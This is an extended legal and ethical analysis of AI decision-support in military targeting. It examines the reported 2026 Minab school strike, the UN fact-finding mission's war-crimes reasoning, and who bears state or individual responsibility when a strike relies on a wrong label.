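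Sullivan argues that commanders cannot make the required judgement from a recommendation whose basis they cannot assess. Kwik and Van Engers object to fully opaque AI because many rules presuppose that users can foresee what a system will do. They expressly exclude software that supports tactical decisions, so they do not themselves apply their conclusion to the recommendations on the officer's screen.

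The best argument for this second position is that an officer who accepts the label because the system is usually right has no particular fact to watch for, and so will find it hard to notice when the strike should be cancelled. If the officer instead believes that the house is a command post because of lorries at night, learning that the lorries belong to a bakery would remove the reason for the belief. Even an accurate percentage for how often the system is right does not give the officer such a fact to watch for.

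This is a strong objection to striking on the label alone, but it does not show that the label is worthless. People act sensibly on signals they cannot explain. The pilot at Kunduz could not say what felt wrong, but his unease was still a good reason to wait. Waiting usually does much less harm than bombing the wrong people, so a warning can justify a delay without the explanation that a strike would require.

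The third position is that reliance is lawful under stated conditions. Wolf comes close to this by treating the measurement of error rates as a precaution. The Cove proposes a procedure in which the operator reads out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model and any doubt about the data, and the commander acknowledges each before authorising the strike. Riskier strikes would need a second person's approval, and the legal officer would ask whether the target is lawful on evidence "independent of the AI".

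That last condition may be too strict. In the first invented town, the drone check passed 95 per cent of military objectives and 5 per cent of civilian buildings. If it performed equally well on any building in the town, a building picked at random that passed would have only about a 28 per cent chance of being a military objective. The label alone gives a 65 per cent chance, and the label and the check together give 97 per cent. If the evidence apart from the label always had to be enough by itself, the officer would have to ignore a large part of what makes the conclusion reliable. The Cove's question is still worth asking, because the strike should normally not go ahead if the answer is "there is none".

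The third position is the most convincing, since the law already lets the care required vary with the time available and the danger to civilians. For the house, the conditions might be that testers tried this version of the system on similar houses in similar weather, that the officer knows the results and roughly how many marked houses are real objectives, and that someone has looked for signs of a family. If any of these is missing and the strike can wait, the officer should wait. The danger is that the conditions become routine, so that a tired commander can acknowledge "confidence 0.94" forty times in a night without thinking about what it means.

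### Questioning an informant and testing a classifier

An officer can sometimes expose an informant's guess by asking new questions, but repeating the old one does much less. Klein's staff could have asked the man, through the interpreter, how far away he stood, what the people were carrying and whether there were boys among them. If his seven answers had been independent reports, each with a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that all seven were wrong would have been about one in 78,000. But if the man could not see properly, or the interpreter chose the wrong word, the same fault affected every answer and the chance stayed near 20 per cent. Running a classifier seven times on the same picture of the house would be no better than repeating the question.

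Nobody can question a classifier in this way, but engineers can test it on thousands of houses. An informant may have given only ten reports that anyone could check. Even if all ten were right, his true error rate could be as high as 26 per cent. The same calculation gives a limit of 0.1 per cent for a classifier with no errors in 3,000 cases. Testers can also add snow or a telephone mast to the pictures and see whether the classifier's output changes, but they cannot have an informant repeat the same observation a thousand times.

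These advantages help only if the force uses them. An informant's report is little better than a rumour if nobody has questioned the informant properly. An officer who relies on a classifier has no person to question, and if nobody has tested it on houses, the officer has no record to rely on either.

Informants may lie for money or to settle a feud, and an officer can ask who stands to gain. A classifier has no motive to lie, although an enemy can learn how to make it misidentify targets. Its mistakes also spread further. An officer can stop using an informant who is wrong about one house, but a classifier that mistakes telephone masts for military antennas will do so in every town where the force uses it, and dozens of officers may have acted on the mistake before anyone investigates the first strike.

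## The Minab school strike of February 2026

A wrong entry in a shared database can spread much like a classifier's mistake. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in the south of the country, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. American databases reportedly still listed the building as part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), and American forces were using the Maven Smart System to prepare targets.

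The reported faults were an old record that nobody had corrected and a belief among some staff that the software would notice such errors. No source shows an AI system deciding to strike the school, and nobody has reported that a classifier mistook it for a military building. The difference between an outdated record and a classifier error would not help the officer looking at the house with the red outline, because a label copied from an old database can look the same on the screen as one computed from last night's video.

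### What is established

Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* describes three missiles striking the compound in quick succession. Between 170 and 264 students were there, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. The school had been open since 2016, and a wall separated it from an IRGC naval complex. The Times of Israel's *UN mission* quotes UN investigators on features visible to anyone before the strike, including children's murals on the outside walls, a school sign and playground areas.

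An analyst could have identified the building as a school without secret intelligence. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, satellite pictures show that the school and the base were part of one compound in 2013, but that by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. Reuters also found the school in Iranian business listings, as Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* notes.

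There is strong evidence that the United States fired the missiles, though its government has not formally accepted that it did. In March President Trump suggested that Iran might be responsible because "other nations have Tomahawks", according to The National's *Iran protest crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity, UN mission says* (2026). Reuters first reported that American forces had probably carried out the strike (Ali and Stewart, 2026). An American official and another person familiar with the targeting confirmed that the Pentagon's initial investigation also indicated American responsibility, according to a Washington Post article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In the newsletter article *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, Shalev (2026) writes that only the United States fires Tomahawks in this war. Shalev also writes that Admiral Brad Cooper,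 the head of US Central Command, conceded on 19 May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

### The death toll

Published death tolls for the strike range from 156 to at least 175. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* gives the highest figure, while *When Intelligence Fails* gives at least 165. Five UN experts cited at least 168 deaths in a 20 July letter to Israel's government, which the UN human rights office has published (OHCHR, 2026).

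The most detailed counts are lower. According to Shalev, Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren and 26 teachers, although the categories Shalev lists for that count add up to 155. Independent investigators counted 157 dead, of whom 123 were children. The UN mission gives a total of 178 deaths for two strikes that day and attributes 22 of them to an attack on a sports complex in Lamerd, which leaves 156 for the school.

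A toll of about 156 therefore seems the most reliable, though it depends largely on reports from Iranian officials. The exact number hardly affects the legal analysis, which concerns what the attackers knew and could have found out before the strike.

### What officials said about the Pentagon's inquiry

The Pentagon has not published its investigation and said in September that it was still going on. The fullest account comes from officials familiar with the findings who spoke to Bloomberg that month. The New Indian Express retells their account.

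Years before the war, American intelligence had classified the site as an IRGC facility. The classification was presumably right at the time, but nobody updated it after the site changed. In 2019 an analyst noticed some of the changes and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database used for targeting, and the entry in that database was still uncorrected more than six years later.

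Diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the attack. Planners then had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets, which would normally have taken much longer. American forces reportedly struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting staff, legal advisers and commanders all reviewed the site. Confidence that it was military stayed high throughout. Central Command's civilian-harm team, which the Pentagon had cut from ten people to one, did not review it. Some military personnel expected Maven to find outdated or inconsistent intelligence behind proposed targets.

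Other reporting supports much of this account. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, also describes the analyst's note and the unconnected systems. According to The New Arab, a CNN source said that officials knew within days how the mistake had happened and that "it was obviously old info". But several newspapers may have spoken to the same few officials, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence. These officials may also have reasons to blame a policy they opposed or a product they disliked. The old classification is the best-supported part of the account, because satellite pictures show that the site had changed and reports from March onwards blame outdated data. The claim about what staff expected from Maven has less support, and no public figure shows how many of them expected it.

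The UN mission says the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. This is hard to fit into the account above, but both may be true, because a planner could have combined such a tip with the old entry. The difference matters because a commander may leave the site. If the tip was recent, planners could argue that they had to act quickly, but they would then have to explain why they aimed at a building on the school's side of the wall.

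### Maven's part in the war

The Post reported in March that Maven was generating and prioritising targets for the campaign. The Decoder, relying on earlier reports, writes that Anthropic's Claude model, used within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Cooper said that AI helped his staff process large amounts of information quickly, and that people made the final decisions on what to attack and when.

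Semafor's unnamed sources blame people for the strike. The article says that military AI mostly helps find unknown or moving targets, whereas the IRGC complex in Minab was a fixed site that the armed forces already knew about. If so, Maven did not have to find or classify the school. It may only have taken in the existing record and set the site's place in the order of attack.

These accounts differ on how much Maven did, and "suggested" could mean anything from finding a target to sorting an existing list. None of them describes what Maven displayed for the school. It might have shown the date of the last review or a recent picture, or only a name and a category. Without that information, nobody outside the inquiry can tell whether users ignored a warning or never received one.

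Palantir, which makes Maven, denies that its software caused the failure and says there is no evidence that it did. The company also says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in the intelligence. The reported facts are consistent with this position. A program that accurately displays a wrong record is working as designed, and the armed forces had their own analysts to keep the record up to date.

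Palantir's reply leaves unclear what users had been told about Maven. If staff wrongly believed that it checked for stale intelligence, either somebody failed to explain the product or the explanation was ignored. The public accounts do not show which. A test page like the one the officer needs should list the checks a system does not carry out, as well as its error rates.

Palantir has since developed features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for information that could disqualify it, according to Bloomberg. This suggests that such a check was technically possible, but it doesn't prove that the earlier version was defective, since companies often add safeguards after an accident.

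The new features could also make things worse if people rely on them too much. Suppose ten of 1,000 entries are out of date and staff find seven, leaving three. Adding a software check that finds six of the ten would leave about one, if staff kept working as before and the two checks missed different things. But if staff stopped looking, four would remain. An armed force therefore needs to measure the errors that remain after both staff and software have checked the entries.

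Speed is a broader argument against AI. Even if Maven did nothing wrong with this record, it probably helped planners prepare 1,000 targets in days, which left less time to examine each one. Defenders of AI can reply that an outdated database contributed to the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade long before such software existed, when planners had far fewer targets to prepare. Outdated data can cause errors in a slow process too, but a faster one puts more outdated entries through the same weak checks. If each entry had a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly listing a civilian building, the chance of hitting at least one such building would be about 1 per cent for a force that struck ten targets and about 63 per cent for one that struck 1,000.

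### What each person could have checked

The table shows what the people and organisations involved reportedly knew. The last column is mostly inference. The only assumption officials reportedly described is that some personnel expected Maven to catch stale information.

| Who | What they reportedly knew | What they could have checked | What they may have assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The analyst in 2019 | The site had changed | Whether the targeting database had changed too | That the note would reach whoever needed it |
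| Staff responsible for the targeting database | The old IRGC entry | Its age, and notes in other systems | That analysts would report any change to them |
| Targeting staff and imagery specialists | The same entry, which they trusted | A recent picture, or an ordinary map | That Maven would flag old data |
| Legal advisers | The site as others described it | The evidence for its present use | That intelligence staff had verified it |
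| Commanders | That they had over 1,000 targets and only days to review them | The age of the entries, and who had reviewed each | That several approvals meant several separate checks |
| Palantir | Not publicly known | What users expected Maven to detect | That the armed forces maintained their own data |

The imagery specialists' role in the strike is the hardest to explain. Pictures taken years earlier showed walls, separate entrances, a playground and sports markings. Perhaps the specialists saw only an older picture, or a new one that covered too little of the site. They may also have seen the playground and taken it for a military base's sports ground because the word "IRGC" was in the file. An inquiry should establish which picture they had on their screens, because each explanation calls for a different remedy. For example, a newer picture would not have helped specialists who had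 already decided that the site was military.

The rules on doubt protect schools as well as houses, but only when someone doubts that the building is military. Here the entry seemed to show reviewers that it was, and nobody reported being unsure. Telling them to presume that a school is civilian would have changed nothing, because they did not know it was a school. They needed an instruction to look for signs of civilian use even when the file seemed conclusive.

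The age of the entry was probably the easiest thing to check. A database that records when someone last reviewed each target can list every entry not reviewed in the past two years in a few seconds, without any AI. If the list was long, planners could have moved the oldest entries to the second or third day and had analysts look at new pictures first. Commanders would object that an opening attack depends on surprise and that a base left alone may launch missiles or drones. That could justify striking an active launch site without delay, but it is a weaker reason for striking a particular building when nobody has confirmed what is inside.

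The civilian-harm team could have had another chance to notice the school. At ten minutes per target, one person would need about 167 hours to review 1,000 targets, or two weeks of twelve-hour days. Ten people would need about a day and a half. They might still have missed the school if they used the same database. But their task is to look for civilians, so they have more reason to examine the area around a base than someone looking for the base itself.

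The Rendulic rule requires a court to judge these people without hindsight. A targeting officer with hundreds of files may reasonably have trusted an entry that other specialists had approved. The people who organised the work have a weaker defence under the rule. The school's sign, its separate entrance and the 2019 note all existed before the attack, so using them would not have required hindsight. The failure to connect the two databases was also years old when the talks collapsed, so the rush cannot excuse it.

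### The UN mission's finding

The Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a panel of three experts that the UN Human Rights Council created in 2022, published its report, A/HRC/63/61, on 17 September 2026. According to The Times of Israel, the report draws on satellite images, photographs, videos, information from experts and interviews with 73 people. It also finds that Iran committed crimes against humanity when it suppressed mass protests.

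The mission finds that the Minab school was a clearly identifiable civilian object and that there is no evidence of military use. It also finds that the United States relied on outdated data and failed to verify that the building was a military objective. The most disputed part of its reasoning, quoted in Common Dreams' *UN Experts Say US War Crimes Likely in Iran School, Sports Complex*, is that this failure "went beyond mere negligence" because the United States attacked "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". The mission calls this reckless and concludes, on a standard of "reasonable grounds to believe", that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and therefore an American war crime.

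The mission also cites public statements by Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as signs that the government had given less priority to protecting civilians and complying with the law. Early in the war, Hegseth said American forces would do without "stupid rules of engagement".

"Reasonable grounds to believe" is a much lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and the mission has no power to try anyone. The mission also had no answers from the United States and no full account of the Pentagon's inquiry, as it acknowledges in a paragraph reproduced in Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026). According to Shalev, the investigators wrote to Washington three times.

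### Was anyone aware of the risk?

The Opinio Juris article appeared two days after the report and does not accept its war-crimes reasoning, although its author has repeatedly called the attack on Iran an act of aggression and has "no doubt" that both the United States and Israel committed war crimes during the war. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, takes the milder view that the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

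The word "aware" is the weak point, because the officials who spoke to Bloomberg described a chain of people who were confident that the site was military. If their account is accurate, the murals and the playground support a finding of negligence, since the staff should have known the site was a school, but don't show that any of them suspected this and went ahead.

Courts rarely have direct evidence of what someone was thinking, so they have to infer it from conduct. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* explains that failing to take precautions is not itself a war crime, but that gross failures to verify a target can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. When a check would have taken minutes and a mistake could kill a hundred children, a judge might infer that whoever skipped the check knew they were taking a risk. This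 inference is stronger against someone who decided to skip the check than against someone who believed another person had done it.

Another answer is to consider what senior planners might have known. A senior planner could have been confident about every individual file and still have known that the database contained old entries, that the review had been rushed and that almost nobody was checking for civilians. That planner would have known that the list as a whole probably contained mistakes. An earlier Lawfare article similarly argues that the investigation should consider whether Hegseth's dismantling of the structures for reducing civilian harm played a part.

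But a prosecutor would have to show awareness of a substantial risk to this building, not just knowledge that a long list probably contains some mistake. That would take more specific evidence, such as a warning that entries near Minab had not been reviewed for years, or an order to skip a check that staff had asked for. No such evidence has become public.

The 2019 analyst knew that the site had changed, but the people who approved the strike apparently did not. The mission's statement that "the US" was aware of the risk could be true if it refers to the combined knowledge of government employees. In a criminal trial, however, the prosecution has to show that a particular defendant had the required state of mind, and it cannot combine the analyst's knowledge with the commander's decision.

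The public evidence is therefore consistent with recklessness but does not prove it. The reported facts fit negligence at least as well. The Pentagon holds the records that could settle the matter, which should show who could open the 2019 note, how old the entry appeared to be and whether anyone asked for more time.

### Was the attack indiscriminate?

Under Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I, an attack is indiscriminate if it is not directed at a specific military objective, or if it uses a weapon that cannot be directed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. The mission found that the missiles used in Lamerd scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and nearby homes and could not be aimed at a specific military objective, which easily fits this definition. US Central Command has denied launching any strikes into Lamerd that day.

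At Minab a precise weapon hit a building that the planners apparently meant to hit, but they were wrong about what it was. If the attack were indiscriminate simply because the school was not a military objective, every honest mistake about a building would make an attack indiscriminate, even when the commander had checked everything. The mission avoids this result by relying on recklessness, so its classification of the attack as indiscriminate also depends on the disputed finding about awareness.

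Article 85 of the Protocol makes an indiscriminate attack a grave breach only if the attacker knows that it will cause excessive civilian harm, and the Rome Statute has no separate crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The United States has joined neither treaty, so the mission's conclusion has to rest on customary law, where the required state of mind is less clearly defined.

It is much easier to argue that the strike broke the duty to verify. In *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) devote the first part of their analysis, which appeared on 17 November, to whether the strike violated the law of armed conflict. A state can violate that law without any individual committing a war crime. Planners had days to examine a fixed building, its use was visible from above and recorded in public listings, and a colleague had already noticed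 the change. Unless the Pentagon can explain why nobody could look at a recent picture in that time, it seems hard to argue that planners did "everything feasible" to verify the target. The reported tip about a commander might be part of such an explanation, but it would also have been a reason to look at the site again.

An analysis in *Minab revisited*, a March post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, reaches a similar intermediate position. In this view, the failures do not necessarily meet the Rome Statute's standard of wilfulness but are far worse than an ordinary mistake, and Article 92 of the American military code, which covers dereliction of duty, is a more realistic option. The analysis also raises the question of whether anyone reassessed the target between the first missile and the next two. There may have been no opportunity if the missiles were already in the air, but planners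 who intend to fire three in quick succession have all the more reason to check the target beforehand.

### The American reply

The US government has rejected the mission's report without answering it in detail. Okezone's *Pakar PBB* (2026) reports that a State Department official said the United States does not recognise the validity of the findings. The Pentagon declined to comment on an outside organisation's report. White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly said that the Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

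The government is entitled to reject the mission's legal conclusion, and criticism of it from lawyers who have no sympathy for the war shows that there are serious grounds for doing so. But those grounds concern the attackers' state of mind, and only the government has the evidence on that. Trump said in June, citing an investigation, that "nobody" had purposefully attacked the school. This is probably true, and it would answer an accusation of intentional killing. But three months later the mission alleged recklessness, which does not require that anyone wanted to hit a school.

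## Who answers for a wrong strike

Suppose the two-storey building with the walled yard was a school, and the strike killed thirty children. An investigator has to consider the state's responsibility separately from any individual's guilt. The state is responsible if its forces failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, whatever anyone intended or knew. A person is guilty of a war crime only if that person had the required intent or knowledge. When many people prepare an attack and each knows only a little, it is possible that none of them had it.

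### Everyone who contributed

In this hypothetical case, the investigator's file contains the following facts. An operator at a terminal noticed a school bus in the previous night's video, saw no significance in it, and passed the recommendation on without comment. The officer approved the strike after 70 seconds. A colonel had set a quota of 200 approved targets a day and lowered the system's threshold to reach it. An official at the defence ministry had allowed a new version of the software into service without a test on schools. Engineers at the supplier knew from their own trials that this version sometimes mistook schools for barracks, because both have walled yards and groups of people who arrive at fixed hours.

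| Who | Possible legal basis | What one must prove | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer who approved | War crime of attacking civilians; neglect of duty | Intent to hit a civilian building; for neglect, only a duty and a careless breach | The officer believed the label |
| The operator | Complicity; neglect of duty | Help given in order to facilitate a crime; for neglect, a duty to report the bus | The officer may have committed no crime |
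| The colonel | Command responsibility; ordering unlawful attacks; discipline | A crime by subordinates that the colonel should have known about, or the colonel's own intent | Honest mistakes by subordinates are not crimes |
| The official | Complicity; discipline | Help given in order to facilitate a crime; for discipline, a testing rule the official broke | Others decided later how to use the system |
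| The supplier | Complicity by its staff; a civil claim for a defective product | Help given in order to facilitate a crime; for the civil claim, a defect that caused the deaths | Legal protection for military contractors, and secrecy |

### The officer and the operator

An officer who honestly took the building for a barracks did not intend to attack civilians. The 70 seconds show that the officer checked very little, but not that the officer suspected anything. A prosecutor would want evidence of a warning, such as a message about the bus that the officer read before approving. Without such evidence, the more likely finding is that a reasonable commander would have opened the video. Failing to open it would be a breach of the duty to verify and perhaps a disciplinary offence.

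The operator had better information than the officer but could not approve the strike. Under article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute, a person who assists a crime is guilty only if they do so "for the purpose of facilitating" it. An operator who missed the significance of a bus had no such purpose, and if the officer committed no crime, there was no crime for the operator to assist.

The result would be different if the operator had recognised the school and deleted the video so that the officer would bomb it. Article 25(3)(a) covers committing a crime through another person, even an innocent one, so the operator could be the main offender even though the officer was not guilty of any crime. The same reasoning would apply to an engineer who secretly trained the software to mark schools as targets.

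### The superior who set the pace

Command responsibility makes a superior liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. Under article 28 of the Rome Statute, the subordinates must be under the commander's effective command and control, and their crimes must result from the commander's failure to control them properly. The commander must have known, or "should have known", that they were committing or about to commit crimes. The commander must also have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes, or to refer them for investigation.

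Under article 28's "should have known" standard, a colonel who never asked what the software's recommendations were hitting can be responsible for subordinates' crimes without having known about them. But someone under the colonel's command must still have committed a crime, with the intent and knowledge that crime requires. If the officer and the operator made honest mistakes, article 28 does not apply to the colonel, however irresponsible the quota was.

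Treating the software as the subordinate would not fill this gap. The doctrine fits people because a commander can train them, order them to stop and have them tried, and because they can commit crimes. Engineers can retrain a classifier and the colonel can switch it off, but the classifier has no intent, so its wrong label is not a crime for which the colonel could be liable.

Even proven crimes by soldiers may not be enough to convict their commander. The ICC convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba in 2016 over murder, rape and pillage by his militia in the Central African Republic. A majority of the appeal judges acquitted him in 2018, partly because they found that the trial judges had given too little weight to the difficulties he faced as a remote commander.

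Article 86(2) of Additional Protocol I is wider in one respect. It allows "penal or disciplinary" responsibility for a superior who had information pointing to a subordinate's breach of the Protocol and did not take all feasible measures against it. Failing to verify a target is a breach even if nobody meant any harm. A colonel who knew that officers were approving strikes in about a minute, without opening the video, could therefore face discipline even if no subordinate had committed a war crime.

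The colonel's own decisions may be easier to judge than the colonel's supervision of others. Choosing the quota and the threshold was part of planning attacks, so the duty to verify applied to the colonel directly. Suppose staff had reported that 12 of the last 40 strikes they investigated had hit civilian buildings. At that rate, 200 approved strikes a day would hit about 60 civilian buildings. A colonel who read the report and kept the quota would find it very hard to call the strike on the school an unforeseeable accident. Against a war-crimes charge, though, the defence would argue that the colonel knew an error rate but nothing about this school.

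### Military discipline

Armed forces can discipline their members for carelessness, which the main war crimes do not cover. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Its crew had been looking for a different building. The American inquiry found that some of those involved had broken the law of armed conflict, but that this was not a war crime because they had not meant to hit a hospital. The military disciplined sixteen people, with measures such as reprimands and removal from command, but court-martialled nobody.

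Often no one is held accountable for a wrong strike. In May 2023 American forces killed Lutfi Hasan Masto, a civilian in Syria, after mistaking him for an al-Qaeda target. CENTCOM concluded that the strike had complied with the law of armed conflict and its own policies, though several things could be improved. The inquiry recommended no accountability actions, according to CBS News' *U.S. military concludes airstrike in Syria last May killed a civilian*. Nothing published about the case mentions AI. Everyone may have acted reasonably on bad intelligence, but outsiders cannot check because much of the inquiry is classified.

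Under Article 92 of the American military code, an officer can be derelict only if they had a duty and knew, or reasonably should have known, about it. If no order required the officer to open the latest video, the defence can argue that everyone in the unit relied on the label. A written rule tells the officer what to do and makes a later case much easier to prove.

The official who cleared the software is in a similar position. The clearance came months before the strike, and other people later decided where to use the system and at what threshold. If a regulation required tests on each type of building and the official signed without them, the official can at least be disciplined for a plain breach, but if it required only "robust testing", the official can say that the tests seemed robust.

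### The responsibility of the state

Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces" and liable to pay compensation "if the case demands". The United States is not a party to the Protocol, but it is a party to the Hague Convention of 1907 on land warfare, which has almost the same rule in its article 3.

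The investigator can easily link the strike to the state. The operator, the officer and the colonel belong to its armed forces, and a ministry official acts for it under general international law. The supplier's engineers usually do not act for the state, but its own forces used their product to attack a school, so the government cannot shift responsibility for the attack to the company by citing the label.

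A breach is also easier to prove than a crime, because the duty to verify does not require criminal intent and the investigator need not settle which person was most at fault. One member of the force had seen the bus, anyone could have opened the video, and the forces were hurrying to meet a quota. It would be hard to argue that they had done everything feasible. But if they had, the strike might not have broken any rule on verification, and the state might owe nothing to the families of the thirty children killed.

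A state is responsible for its forces' attacks even when an ally's software recommended the target. The Cove discusses an Australian commander who receives target recommendations from an ally's model and must answer for them, though he or she "neither built nor reviewed" them. If that commander bombs the school, Australia is responsible. The ally may be responsible as well if it knowingly helped with an unlawful attack, though supplying an imperfect model in good faith would hardly qualify.

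A state responsible for a breach must make reparation and must stop the breach if it is continuing. It may also have to give assurances that it won't repeat the breach. With a classifier, those assurances could matter more than compensation, because an army that keeps using a version that misclassifies schools as barracks may make the same mistake again.

### Who can enforce these rules

The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and the United States ended its general acceptance in the 1980s. Iran sued there over Flight 655, the airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down, and the two states settled in 1996. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the families of the Iranian victims but did not admit liability.

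Families who sue on their own usually fail. Foreign courts normally grant a state immunity for what its armed forces do in war. American courts may decline to examine the target at all. In *El-Shifa v. United States* (2010), the owners of a Sudanese medicine factory that American missiles had destroyed in 1998 sued, denying any link to terrorism or chemical weapons. The appeals court held that whether the attack was justified was a political question, which courts cannot decide.

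The ICC can normally act only if the suspect is a national of a member state or the crime took place on a member's territory. The United States, Israel and Iran are not members, so a strike like the one at Minab would fall outside its jurisdiction unless Iran accepted that jurisdiction for the case or the UN Security Council referred it. Even a clear breach of the law of armed conflict may therefore never reach an international court. The ICC does have jurisdiction over strikes in Gaza, because Palestine joined in 2015. *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) considers American accountability for the Minab strike under the law of armed conflict.

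In most cases, the attacker's own authorities decide whether to charge anyone. They have the evidence, but they may also have bought the system, praised it in public and set the quota.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a version of this problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), before armies had such systems. He argued that we hold the maker or user of a machine responsible because that person can control it and predict what it will do. If a machine learns after it leaves the factory, its maker and user can lose that ability. Blaming them would then be unjust, and there is nobody else to blame.

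Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons that choose their own targets in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argues that the programmer may have warned of the weapon's limits and cannot foresee its choices, that the commander does not control which target it picks, and that punishing a machine makes no sense because it cannot suffer. Sparrow holds that just war requires someone we can fairly hold responsible for the deaths, and concludes that using such weapons is wrong.

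Both arguments concern machines that act by themselves, but a person approved the strike on the school. One reply is that responsibility lies with those who chose to rely on the system. The colonel chose to lower the threshold, and not knowing what a machine will do is a reason to keep it away from decisions about schools. Sparrow anticipates this reply for autonomous weapons. He accepts that a commander who fires inaccurate artillery takes responsibility for where the shells land, but thinks it becomes unfair to hold the commander responsible once the weapon really chooses its own targets.

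The reply is convincing about the colonel and the state, but less so about the officer, who did not choose the system, could not see its reasons and had a queue to clear. It also establishes blame but not a crime, since choosing an unreliable tool is different from intending to kill children.

Fault can also be spread among so many people that no one person seems to have enough of it. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, after a 1980 article by Dennis Thompson. Suppose a force has five independent checks, each of which catches half of the wrong targets. If all five work, about 3 per cent of wrong targets get through. If one person skips a check, about 6 per cent do. Each person can truthfully say that their lapse alone would have made little difference, but if all five skip their checks, every wrong target gets through.

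This calculation is a poor excuse for any of the five, because each check matters more as the others fail. A person who knows that colleagues are skipping their checks has a stronger duty to carry out the last one. The person in charge of the whole process, in this case the colonel, must also notice that all five checks have stopped working.

The gap existed before AI. The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which involved no classifier, led to one dismissal and several reprimands. Criminal law deliberately leaves honest mistakes unpunished, and few people would want to imprison an officer who checked everything and was still wrong. AI can produce such mistakes in large numbers, with each person further from the evidence. The more serious gap is that careless institutions can escape responsibility and victims' families can go uncompensated, and closing it does not require proving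 that anyone committed a war crime.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human can wrongly take the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. She compares this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447, where blame fell on operators or pilots who shared control with automated systems.

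Lyngaas reports that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but otherwise sets no explicit limits on where armed forces may use AI in targeting. All the responsibility therefore falls on the officer who approves the strike, who could easily be blamed for a system failure they had little power to prevent. At a congressional hearing in September 2026, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

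Still, Elish's point is no defence for an officer who had time to open the video but did not. An investigator can separate the two cases by asking what the officer could have changed. Most of the fault lies with the colonel if the officer had only 70 seconds because 200 buildings were waiting, but the fault is largely the officer's if he or she had an hour and used 70 seconds of it.

### Proposals to change the rules

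In *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016), Rebecca Crootof argued that states should be strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault, when an autonomous weapon causes harm that seriously violates the law of war. Her later article *War Torts* (2022) extends the idea to civilian harm in armed conflict generally, whether or not the attack was lawful. Under this approach, the families at the school would have to show that the strike killed their children, but not what the officer believed.

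The wider version, which covers all civilian harm, is better for decision-support systems. If compensation depended on AI having played a part, families would first have to prove that it had, and the attacker would hold all the evidence. The wider version also gives an army no reason to hide the software or to avoid a safer system just because it is automated. The main difficulty is political, since the states that carry out the most air strikes would have to agree to pay the most. A rich state might also come to treat the payments as a routine expense, so compensation could not replace discipline or prosecution.

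In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) want to keep criminal liability based on personal guilt but extend it to more people. They reject strict criminal liability, which would need a new treaty and an amended Rome Statute. They also reject attempts to derive strict liability from the Yugoslavia tribunal's doctrine of joint criminal enterprise. The broadest form of that doctrine still requires the crime to be foreseeable, the Cambodia tribunal refused to apply it, and the Rome Statute does not mention it.

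One proposal is for judges to treat decision-support systems as "digital subordinates". A commander's duty to train soldiers would become a duty to design, test and update the software properly, and the duty to intervene would require the means to monitor and stop it. Punishment would fall on the people behind the system, and developers, procurement officers and operators could all count as commanders of the part they control.

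Their second idea, the "digital co-perpetrator", would treat people who knowingly contribute to a system that makes unlawful attacks more likely as accessories, even if they did not intend the particular attack. Scharf and Bazzy base this on the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader whom the ICC convicted as an accessory in 2014 for his contribution to an attack on the village of Bogoro. They think this would remove an incentive for developers and commanders to stay ignorant of how their systems work.

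The proposal identifies the right people but fits poorly with the wording of the Statute. Article 28 applies only when forces commit crimes, and calling software a subordinate does not give it the intent that a crime requires. A developer may control the code but has no effective command over the officer. The judges convicted Katanga for helping fighters who meant to attack civilians, under an article that requires a group with a common criminal purpose. In the school case, the people using the software were trying to hit barracks. Judges may not extend the definition of a crime by analogy, and defendants would argue that the same caution should apply to who counts as an accomplice.

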